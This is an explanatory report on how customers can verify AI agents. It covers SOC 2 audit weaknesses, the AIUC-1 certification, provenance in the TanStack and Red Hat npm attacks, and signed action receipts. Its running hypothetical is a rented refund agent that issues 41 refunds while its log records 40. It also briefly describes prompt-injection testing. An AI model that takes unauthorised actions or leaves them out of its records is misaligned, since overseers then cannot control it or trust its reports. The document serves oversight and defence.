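Compliance software companies can add to the pressure, because an auditor that gets most of its clients through one such company may be reluctant to upset it. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that may threaten an auditor's independence. Some let the software company set deadlines or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. Others forbid the auditor to criticise the software company, or require the auditor to pay it for access to evidence. In a bundled deal, the software company sells the examination as part of a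 package and sets the fee. AICPA rules require the auditor to set the fee, and independence may suffer if a third party controls it.

Such a package can be cheap, according to DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve. Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard. A low price doesn't prove that nobody did the work, but a customer can reasonably ask how many hours of an auditor's time the $6,000 covered.

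### Is SOC 2 itself at fault?

Chio, whose company sells software for assessing vendors, argues that the Delve case exposed a weakness in SOC 2 itself. Customers ask whether a vendor has a report, Chio says, when they should ask whether the vendor does what the report describes. They trust the report because they assume a proper audit took place, but even a proper audit may describe conditions from months earlier. jcmunera writes in *Too sassy for compliance 2* that the structural problems in DeepDelver's article were already familiar to people who assess companies for a living.

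Accountants reply that the standards already forbid what DeepDelver alleges. An auditor must be independent, design the tests and form an opinion from the evidence. Pawlicki says that most vendors hire credible firms and that a report signed by someone who did no work has "zero value". On this view, the remedy is to enforce the rules and read the reports.

Oliver's comparison with BF Borgers, an American audit firm, gives this reply some support. The SEC charged the firm with fabricating audit documentation in connection with more than 1,500 filings. This allegedly happened even though financial audits of public companies have a dedicated regulator, so replacing SOC 2 with another standard would not stop auditors from signing off on work they had not done. Oliver blames weak penalties for this misconduct.

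DeepDelver's experience also suggests that many customers never read the reports. Some large companies accepted the report without opening it. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company had no penetration test to show them and lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. These customers found the problem by asking for the underlying evidence, which required no new standard.

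If the allegations are true, the auditors failed first, but the way SOC 2 works made their failure hard to see. The reports are confidential, and a customer usually reads only one from a given auditor, so the copied results were discovered only after a leak. A careful reader of a single report could still have noticed that the explanation for the insurance control was about cyber incidents.

Even a good audit leaves a gap if the vendor describes more than the auditor tests. DeepDelver examined a different audit firm's report on Lovable, an AI coding company, and found that the tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But Section 3 still contained Delve's standard text, including security measures that the auditor had not tested because they were not on the list of controls. A reader would have been wrong to treat Section 3 as verified.

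### What a reader can check

Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises readers to treat an unclear scope or thin testing as a reason to ask more questions. A customer with a vendor's SOC 2 report can check the following:

- Who signed the report? The customer can look up the firm's licence and its peer-review record. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms in the AICPA's peer-review records. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, a competitor of Delve.
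- Did the auditor work independently? IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends getting written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out the tests. The customer should also ask whether the auditor does business with the vendor's compliance software company, and who set the fee.
- Does the report cover the right service, subjects and dates? A report on the vendor's main product may exclude the agent, and one limited to security does not cover whether refunds were correct.
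- Does Section 4 contain a test for each important claim in Section 3? DeepDelver found that one company, Duos Edge, claimed an examination on all five subjects when the tests covered only security.
- How did the auditor test each control? Inspecting records is better evidence than asking staff, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on asking.
- Do the results make sense? Each one should concern the control beside it. If the auditor wrote that no customer left during the period, a customer who knows of one that did should ask for an explanation.
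- Do other reports from the same auditor contain the same tests and results? Large customers may already have several in their files.
- Can the vendor produce the evidence behind a few of the controls? IANS suggests that companies pick five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists. A customer can ask a vendor to do the same and show the results, though the vendor may refuse unless the contract includes a right of audit.

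## AIUC-1, a certificate written for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that covers risks such as an agent being tricked into paying an improper refund. A vendor can pass a SOC 2 examination without anyone testing for this. AIUC-1 testers try attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, writes the AIUC-1 standard. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million of investment and a plan to offer insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). The AICPA's new offering for AI agents combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Companies whose agents handle money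 have begun to seek the certificate. BlackLine, which sells software for financial operations, announced in November 2026 that it had one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### What the standard requires

In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The response includes the text of the standard's 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in six domains.

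| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop agents from acting beyond their authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the system's activity |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the system for cyber attacks |

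Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and usually some that it "may" have. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a copy of an earlier version of the logging requirement, labels the first kind core and the second supplemental. The July release divides the controls most relevant to an agent's actions as follows.

| Subject | Core | Supplemental |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Record details of the system's activity, such as inputs, processing steps and outputs; store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls | Record the agent's full chain of steps, such as the parameters and results of tool calls, work passed to other agents, and approvals; make the logs tamper-evident |
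| Tool calls | Check and authorise calls; limit their rate and the size of transactions; monitor and log them | Require human approval for sensitive operations |
| Identity and access | Limit the data an agent can reach | Manage each agent's identity, for example with one that others can verify cryptographically; give each agent its own permissions |

A certified vendor should therefore have some record of its agent's tool calls, but the text gives "tracking all tool calls" only as an example of how to monitor them. The details the shop needs about a refund, such as the customer and the amount, would be among a tool call's parameters. The control that names parameters is supplemental, and it is recent enough that the earlier version myctrl.tools copied does not contain it.

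AIUC recommends more than this to financial regulators. In its submission, it proposes that every agent have "a unique, attributable identity" and that banks keep records of tool calls with their parameters and results. It considers such records better evidence than a model's written reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. Banks' riskier uses of AI may justify stricter rules than those in a general standard, but a customer can't assume that a certified vendor follows these recommendations.

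The supplemental control on tamper-evidence refers to making "gaps, omissions, and reordering" detectable. Like a hash chain, though, it cannot reveal an action that the vendor's software never logged.

According to myctrl.tools, typical evidence for the core logging controls is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, perhaps with sample log entries, and the review happens every twelve months. Microsoft could probably have supplied similar screenshots for Copilot in early 2025, even though its log was omitting files at the time.

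Evidence for some other requirements comes from outside the vendor. For both requirements in the Society domain, the core control consists of test results from the developer of the underlying AI model. The security executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the Safety and Society domains. The warning fits Society well but Safety less so, since three Safety requirements call for outside testing every quarter.

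### From gap review to certificate

The vendor first decides which agents to submit. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what counts as one and which tools and data the assessment covers.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process. Schellman, an accounting and security-audit firm, was the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. First, AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the requirements and help the vendor fill the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent with adversarial scenarios, looking for failures such as unsafe tool calls, leaked data and invented facts. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the vendor meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

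AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. To keep it, the vendor must have an audit every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The British standards body BSI now offers the audit too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Quarterly testing is an advantage over an annual report because vendors change their agents often. AIUC's submission lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, added tools and wider permissions. Under the standard, the vendor should define which changes need approval and assign someone to approve each kind. That control does not require the vendor to tell customers about a change, so an agent could run with a new model for weeks before AIUC next tests it.

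### UiPath's certificate

UiPath sells software that companies use to automate office work and build their own agents. On 9 March 2026 it announced that it had become the first "enterprise automation platform" with an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers products including Agents, Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts information from documents. UiPath (2026) reports that outside evaluators tested these products across "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", and that the tests will continue every quarter.

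A scenario is a test case, such as an attempt to make an agent leak data, not a customer's real work. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC bases its scenarios on real incidents, which should make them more realistic than invented attacks. But UiPath's announcement does not report how many scenarios its agents failed, what score they needed to pass, or how AIUC divided the scenarios among the products.

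That division affects how much the tests can show. Suppose AIUC had split 2,000 scenarios evenly among the three named products and the five kinds of risk that Schellman lists. Each product would have faced about 133 tests for unsafe tool calls. Even if it passed every one, its true failure rate on such tests could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 simulations, but customers can't interpret that larger total without the results either.

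The public register adds little. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, listed UiPath on 26 February under version 1.0 of the standard, with a general description of AIUC-1 (*STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*, 2026). Its *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026) repeats that description for an audit-software company, but names no covered agent and reports no test results. A customer who wants those details has to ask for the audit report. AIUC's submission recommends that such reports record the pass criteria, failures, repairs and any retests.

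Customers who build their own agents with UiPath's software choose the instructions, connect the tools and set the permissions, so their agents may behave quite differently from the ones AIUC tested. AIUC acknowledged this to the Financial Stability Board, saying that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer's particular use is properly configured and controlled.

UiPath already held a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor assesses a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, whereas AIUC-1 involves testing particular agents. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* contrasts the question "do you have an AI program?" with whether the company's agents can be trusted under attack. A company with an excellent management system could still have an agent that is easy to fool, so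 AIUC-1 adds something to ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman audited UiPath for both certificates.

### Does the insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, tests their agents and issues the certificates. It also decides which firms may act as auditors. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, an outside accreditation body approved Schellman. UiPath also helped develop AIUC-1 and describes itself as a "Founding Technical Contributor".

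AIUC also sells insurance for the agents. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's log, has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more vendors pass. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

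AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be accurate, since they would lose money if agents they had certified caused damage. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to buy a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. According to Why You Should Join's profile of AIUC, the price of the insurance depends on the audit. Neely argues that premiums will discipline companies faster than any framework document, because an underwriter has to price each risk.

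This is a better answer than a credit-rating agency could have given, since the agencies did not insure the bonds they rated. Its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, and insurers commonly pass part of their risk to others. The argument also applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and UiPath's announcement mentions no policy. An insurer can protect itself without making its certificates more accurate, by charging a risky vendor more or by excluding the most likely kinds of damage from the policy. It also pays only for losses that somebody notices and claims, so AIUC loses nothing if the shop never discovers its 41st refund.

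The outside auditor is a more direct check on AIUC, though the vendor chooses the auditor, as it does for SOC 2. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and never as a consultant, but its February 2026 announcement of the partnership with AIUC lists "certification guidance" among its services. That may only mean explaining the process, but a customer could reasonably ask what it covers. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence".

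### A certified refund agent

AIUC's submission describes a hypothetical case like the shop's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The vendor would show the auditor the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on its transactions, and records of its tool calls. If the vendor had selected the supplemental control, it would also show that a person approves sensitive operations. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

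If the agent resisted the testers' attacks, the shop would have good reason to think an improper refund less likely. This is stronger evidence about the agent's behaviour than an ordinary SOC 2 report offers, because testers have attacked the agent and seen how it responded. But the evidence covers only the tests, and the last one might have been nearly three months old on the day of the 41 refunds. The agent might have met a trick that no tester had tried, or made an ordinary mistake without being attacked.

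The certificate would help even less in deciding whether the vendor's log of 40 refunds was complete. The auditor would have seen how the vendor set up its logging and perhaps a few entries from an earlier date. The core controls don't require anyone to compare the log with the payment processor's records.

Before signing, the shop could check that the certificate covers the agent it is renting, with the same tools and model version, and ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, as Zeltser advises. It could also ask which supplemental controls the vendor has adopted and write the important ones into the contract, starting with full records of tool calls and human approval for large refunds. Those records would make a disputed refund much easier to investigate, though the vendor would still be producing them.

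## Malicious software with valid provenance in the TanStack attack

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to the agent that AIUC tested, so a customer needs to know whether the vendor still runs the same software. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of how a program was built, can partly establish this. The best public evidence of how well these attestations work comes from open-source packages, the ready-made code that developers combine into larger programs, including agents. In May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious package versions, all with valid provenance attestations.

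### What a provenance attestation contains

The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for signed statements about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has three main parts. The subject identifies one or more files by their hashes. The predicate type gives the kind of claim, such as a build record or the results of a security scan, and the predicate holds the claim itself. A statement about the refund agent's software might look like this, simplified from the format that npm packages use:

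| Part | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | refund-agent-2.4, with the hash 9f2c…71e0 | The file that the statement covers |
| Predicate type | SLSA build provenance, version 1 | The kind of claim that follows |
| Predicate: source | The vendor's refund-agent repository, main branch | Where the source code came from |
| Predicate: instructions | The vendor's release workflow | The build instructions that ran |
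| Predicate: builder | A build machine hosted by GitHub | The service that did the building |
| Predicate: run | Run 5120, first attempt | The particular build, so that an investigator can look it up |

To use the statement, a verifier hashes the file and looks for the same hash in the subject. The verifier doesn't compare file names, so the vendor can rename the file without affecting the match.

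GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced attestations of this kind for npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. On npm's website, a green check mark beside a version means it has provenance. Clicking the mark shows links to the source code, the build instructions and the build run, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*.

### How Sigstore signs without a permanent key

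A developer who signs software with the same secret key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service that npm uses for provenance, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The signing software creates a pair of keys. It sends the public key to Sigstore with an identity token, a digital pass that shows who is signing. For an automated build, the build service issues the token, which identifies the project and its release process.
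2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
3. The software signs the file and discards the secret key.
4. The file's hash, the signature and the certificate go into a public transparency log.

A verifier later checks the signature, the identity in the certificate, Sigstore's signature on the certificate, and the log entry, which shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

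Discarding the key prevents anyone from stealing it later, but the signature is then only as trustworthy as the identity token. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as proof of identity. Anyone who can use a project's token can therefore sign as that project. Sigstore publishes every certificate so that projects can spot ones they did not request, but projects must monitor the certificates themselves.

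### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for how far a customer can trust a package's provenance. Its Build track defines three levels, plus a Level 0 for software with no provenance.

| Level | What it requires | How hard the provenance is to forge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | It takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
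| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | It takes a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

At Level 2, a package changed after the build no longer matches the hash in its provenance, and someone who uploads an impostor package under a similar name cannot get provenance that points to the genuine project's source code. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build.

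These levels describe the build platform, and the provenance has no field for them. A verifier has to find out separately which level the named builder meets, and this was disputed after the TanStack attack.

### 84 malicious versions in six minutes

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of them, react-router, normally has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package. *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives these figures.

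The attacker ran code inside TanStack's legitimate build system by exploiting weaknesses in how the project used GitHub's build service. That code could use the project's signing identity, so npm and Sigstore accepted the malicious packages as TanStack's own. The attacker did not need a stolen npm password or a change to TanStack's release instructions.

Anyone who installed one of these versions ran a program that looked for credentials, such as the keys to cloud services and GitHub accounts. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, the program also republished other packages the victim maintained, with the same malware added. Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day. Of those packages, 57 belonged to UiPath, which had received its AIUC-1 certificate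 two months earlier.

The monitoring company Grafana Labs was among the organisations affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders. According to its account, preserved in traeai's *Postmortem*, a researcher posted a detailed public warning at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. TanStack could not remove most of those versions because npm does not let developers remove a package that other packages depend on. It had to ask npm's security staff to remove them, which left the malware available for longer.

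### Was it Build Level 3?

The first report from StepSecurity, the company that detected the attack, described the provenance as "valid SLSA Build Level 3" (Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*). Unit 42 used the same description. If they were right, malware had passed at the highest build level that SLSA defines, and customers would have little reason to ask vendors for that level.

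The SLSA project disputes this. In its analysis of the attack, SLSA agrees that the signatures were genuine but places npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Level 3 requires that a build cannot plant data in storage that another build will use, or otherwise affect a later build, and that build steps cannot access the platform's signing secrets. The TanStack attack broke all of these rules, because an earlier build run had left data that affected the release build, and code in the release build could reach the signing identity.

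The text of the SLSA standard supports SLSA's position, although SLSA has a reputation to protect. Level 3 requires a platform that isolates builds and protects its signing secrets, and the platform TanStack used did not meet this requirement. The malicious packages therefore had valid Level 2 provenance. Kurmi's report includes the provenance of one malicious package, which lists a GitHub-hosted builder but does not state a level.

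The SLSA project also maintains that true Level 3 isolation would have blocked the route the attacker took. That is convincing, but such isolation might not stop every other attack on the same project. SLSA does not cover the setting that first let an outsider's code run, and attackers have used similar settings to steal other credentials.

Level 3 also changes whom the customer has to trust, from every developer who can influence the build at Level 2 to the platform. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared set of build instructions instead of writing its own, so the customer has to trust whoever controls the shared instructions.

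### Why a careful check would have passed

If a customer had checked the provenance of a malicious version before installing it, the hash would have matched, because the provenance statement covered the finished malicious package. The signature was genuine, Sigstore had issued the certificate, and the entry was in the public log.

Even a stricter customer, who accepted a package only if it came from an expected builder, source repository and release process, would have accepted the malicious ones. SLSA recommends such rules because they catch packages built in an unusual place, but the provenance here correctly named GitHub's build machines, TanStack's repository and TanStack's normal release process on the main branch.

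npm's documentation describes the public log entry as showing that "an authorized user published the package". OpenSSF's *Build provenance for all package registries*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation, is more careful. It explains that provenance identifies an automated build process and does not try to link a package to a verified person. The TanStack attack shows why the difference matters, since the release process was authorised but nobody at TanStack had decided to publish those 84 versions.

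Provenance also stays valid after a package is known to be malicious. Sigstore's log is permanent, and a verifier checks only whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. A saved copy of a malicious TanStack version should therefore still pass today. Customers have to check separately whether anyone has reported the version as malicious, for instance in vulnerability databases.

### A second case at Red Hat

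On 1 June 2026, malicious versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat appeared on npm. Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* quotes the security company Wiz as finding that the malicious code entered two of Red Hat's repositories through an employee's GitHub account, "bypassing code review".

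Red Hat confirmed the compromise and later explained that it began when the employee installed a code editor extension that contained malware. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the company found no product that contained the malicious versions and closed the incident on 17 June.

Unit 42 and the SANS Internet Storm Center both report that the malicious versions had valid SLSA provenance because Red Hat's real build system had produced them. Red Hat's bulletin does not discuss provenance.

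The TanStack attacker interfered with the build of clean, approved source code, while the Red Hat attacker put malicious material into the repositories, which the build system then processed. Isolating builds from one another would probably not have stopped the Red Hat attack, because a Level 3 platform still builds malicious source code if someone submits it.

### What other evidence would have added

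Source attestations address the weakness at Red Hat. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, which cover how each change entered a project. A source attestation can record who made a change, whether the project's protections were on, and whether the change received the required review. If customers had required a source attestation, Red Hat's malicious versions should have failed verification, since nobody had reviewed the attacker's changes. The same requirement would have helped TanStack's customers much less. The builds that released the malware began when a TanStack maintainer approved two harmless changes, so the source records would have looked normal.

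An independent rebuild would have been more useful at TanStack than at Red Hat. A rebuilder takes the same source code, builds it on separate machines and publishes its own copy. The data that corrupted TanStack's build was in its build system, so a rebuilder's copy would have been clean. At Red Hat, a rebuilder working from the attacker's changes might have reproduced the malware.

A rebuilder can also detect tampering if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. It compares the hash of its copy with the hash of the published package, and the two differ if the published build was corrupted. If the build is not reproducible, two untampered copies may also differ, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering.

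Monitoring might have exposed the TanStack attack fastest. Both build runs involved had failed TanStack's tests, so the normal publishing step never ran, yet new versions appeared on npm. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during a failed run would have caught this within minutes. Standard provenance verification tools do not check whether the run succeeded.

That alert would have depended on the attacker's mistake. TanStack acknowledged that the malware happened to break its tests and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

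The malicious packages also looked different from clean ones. Kurmi found that the compressed package had grown from 190 kilobytes in a clean version to 905 in a malicious one. The malicious version contained a large file that, according to TanStack's own settings, did not belong in the published package. In the Red Hat attack, Unit 42 examined a file that had grown from about 200 kilobytes to more than four megabytes. A sudden change in size can have an innocent cause, but it gives a customer a reason to inspect the package before installing it.

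Few customers can do all of this for every package they use. SLSA therefore defines a format for a signed summary. A verifier that the customer trusts examines several kinds of evidence and publishes one result in that format. This saves work, but the customer then depends on how thorough that verifier was.

### Changes at GitHub, and later attacks

By the end of July 2026, GitHub had introduced several defences against attacks of this kind:

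- Less trusted build processes have lost the ability to change storage that they share with other processes. This closes a common path from a minor weakness to a project's release process.
- Projects can require a person to approve each new version on npm, using a second authentication factor.
- Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping packages up to date, waits until a version is three days old before proposing it. Security updates are exempt.
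- In its next major version, npm's installation software will stop running packages' install scripts unless the user approves them.

Human approval addresses the TanStack failure most directly, because stolen access to the build system is no longer enough to publish a package. Approval is optional, so a customer has to ask whether a project uses it. The three-day wait would also have protected Dependabot users from the TanStack malware, which outsiders reported within half an hour.

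Attackers have continued to publish malicious packages with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten such versions of one package in August. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

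### What provenance leaves out about an agent

The shop's vendor probably builds its refund agent from many open-source packages. Even if one of them were malicious, the vendor's own provenance would still be valid, because it would correctly name the vendor's source code and builder. To find out whether the agent included an affected package, the shop would need a software bill of materials, which lists the agent's components. A vendor can sign this list as another attestation.

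Someone who downloads an npm package can hash the file, but a rented agent's files stay on the vendor's servers. The shop can therefore check the signature on the refund agent's provenance, but not whether the vendor is running the software it describes. The vendor could show the shop a genuine attestation for version 2.4 while running version 2.3. Detecting this requires some way of measuring software as it loads, such as remote attestation. Rebuilding a rented agent is also harder, since most of the agent products that Staufer and colleagues examined were fully closed-source, and an outsider could rebuild one only if the vendor provided the source code.

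Provenance also does not record the agent's actions, because it describes events that finished before the agent started. The attestation for version 2.4 would be the same whether the agent issued 40 refunds that day or 41, and whether or not anyone had approved them. Some developers use the same signing formats to record an agent's actions, but those records are separate statements made while the agent runs.

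An agent's behaviour also depends on much more than the program the vendor built. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an agent run as a combination of parts that change independently, including the model's weights, the prompts, the tools and the information available at the time. The weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, can change without notice.

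A vendor could sign provenance for some of these parts too. The in-toto format matches files by their hashes, so a statement can cover model weights as well as programs. It could record who produced the weights and how, and anyone with the file could confirm that it had not changed since. But if the vendor rents its model from another company, it may never have the weights file. The model's developer would then have to sign the statement, and the shop would still need evidence that the agent had used that model.

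Signed weights would not show how the model handled a particular refund either. A model with the same weights can approve a request under one prompt and refuse it under another, and the customer's message is part of the prompt. If the vendor stores the agent's instructions outside the packaged software, it could also raise the refund limit without a new build, and the provenance for the program and the weights would remain valid.

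## Action receipts signed on the vendor's side

A provenance attestation describes only how the vendor built the refund agent. In 2026 several engineers proposed formats for signed records of what an agent does afterwards. Each time the agent acts, software running beside it writes a short signed record called an action receipt. A receipt usually includes the hash of the one before it, so the receipts form a hash chain. The shop can check all the receipts on its own computer without access to the vendor's.

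### A receipt for one refund

A receipt for the shop's 17th refund might look like this. The example combines fields from several formats, which differ in their field names and required fields.

| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | refund-agent-2.4 | The agent, as the vendor's software names it |
| Tool | issue_refund | The tool the agent called |
| Hash of the arguments | 5b1e…a07c | The order, customer and amount, in hashed form |
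| Result | Success | Whether the tool call succeeded |
| Policy decision | Allowed | The outcome of the vendor's check on whether to permit the refund |
| Time | 14:32:06 UTC | The reading on the vendor's clock |
| Previous hash | 77d0…13be | The hash of the receipt for refund 16 |
| Signature | e41c…9f08 | The vendor's signature over the other fields |

Hashing the arguments lets the vendor share receipts without exposing customers' details. The shop can't read the amount from the hash, but if it already knows the order, customer and amount, it can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) leaves each vendor to decide how to prepare the data for hashing, so the shop needs to know the vendor's exact method.

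A hash can also reveal more than the vendor intended. If the vendor hashed only the amount, anyone with the receipt could try all 10,000 possible amounts up to £100 and find the one that matches. For such cases, Toraman recommends a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. But then the shop can't check the arguments either, unless the vendor gives it the key.

The policy and result fields are easy to misread. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, warns that a receipt marked "allow" shows that a policy check permitted an action, not that the action took place. Toraman's format has a separate verdict, EXECUTED, which means only that the vendor's system sent or attempted the action. The payment processor might still have rejected the refund. Toraman's receipts can also name an approver, but the vendor's software fills in the name,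 so it is not evidence that the person approved the refund.

### Checking the receipts offline

Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, sets out a check that needs only the file of receipts and the vendor's public key. For each receipt in turn, the shop's software does the following:

1. It reads the receipt. A malformed receipt counts as a failure, and the software must not skip it.
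2. It confirms that every required field is present and holds the right kind of data.
3. It rebuilds the exact sequence of bytes that the vendor signed.
4. It checks the signature, using the public key included in the receipt.
5. It hashes the previous receipt and compares the result with the "previous hash" in this one.
6. It confirms that the public key belongs to the vendor.

If someone had altered receipt 17, its signature would fail at step 4. If someone had removed it, receipt 18 would fail at step 5.

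Step 6 matters because a forger can create a key, sign a whole file of false receipts with it, and include the matching public key in each one, and those receipts would pass the first five steps. The shop therefore has to get the vendor's public key from a source other than the receipts, such as the contract. Farley added a rule against trusting keys found inside receipts after a public test of an earlier version exposed this weakness.

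Step 3 has also caused trouble because two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, which changes the bytes and makes a genuine signature fail. Michael Msebenzi, who built an independent checker for Farley's format, found contradictory instructions in the specification about which bytes to sign. Farley has since corrected them.

### Four drafts, none of them a standard

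These specifications are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF does not endorse it by publishing it. Drafts last at most six months unless updated, and each of these carries a notice to cite it only as work in progress. A vendor that used one of them to advertise "IETF-standard" receipts would be misleading its customers.

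The table compares four drafts from August 2026. The fourth, *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), covers requests to an AI model and not the agent's later actions. Toraman's draft builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), the IETF's architecture for signed statements in transparency logs.

| Draft | What a receipt records | Who signs | Outside log | What it does not prove, among other things |
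|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu | An attempted action and whether it succeeded | A control point running beside the agent | Not required | That every action has a receipt; that the latest receipts are present; the true time |
| Toraman | An action and the verdict on it | The system that permits or sends the agent's actions | Optional, through SCITT | That the record is complete; that a named approver agreed; that the action took effect |
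| Farley | A policy decision about a tool call | The issuer of the decision, typically a relay between the agent and its tools | Optional, through Sigstore | That the action took place; that no receipts are missing from the end |
| Chueayen | Whether a request could go to the AI model | The system that issues the receipt | Not required | That no decision is missing; the true time; that the named model ran |

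Sahu specifies that the control point, rather than the agent, signs the receipts. This gives some protection against a misbehaving agent but much less against the vendor, which would normally run both the agent and the signing software.

Sahu omits outside logs from the basic check because some agents run on disconnected networks and an auditor may not trust the log's operator. The first reason hardly applies to a rented agent, which has to be online to serve its customers. The second is a valid concern, but a log is still useful because the vendor would need the operator's help to hide a change to a registered receipt.

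Another draft, AIMS (AI Identity Management System), is further along in the IETF's process because a working group has adopted it. It requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that its minimum set of fields includes the requested action but not its arguments. Records that met only this minimum could show that the agent requested a refund without showing the amount or the customer.

### Forty valid receipts for 41 refunds

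The vendor's software wrote 40 receipts that day. All 40 pass the shop's checks, but the payment processor's list shows 41 refunds. One refund has no receipt, perhaps because it went out by a route that the recording software did not cover.

If the software doesn't write a receipt for an action, the hash chain shows no gap. Toraman's receipts also carry sequence numbers, but the software numbers only the actions it records, so the shop's file would still run unbroken from 0 to 39.

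Sahu accepts that receipts cannot prove that they record everything an agent did. Chueayen explains that a reviewer can detect an omission only by comparing the receipts with a record that the issuer does not produce. The shop has such a record in the processor's list. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that recipients sign the receipts themselves.

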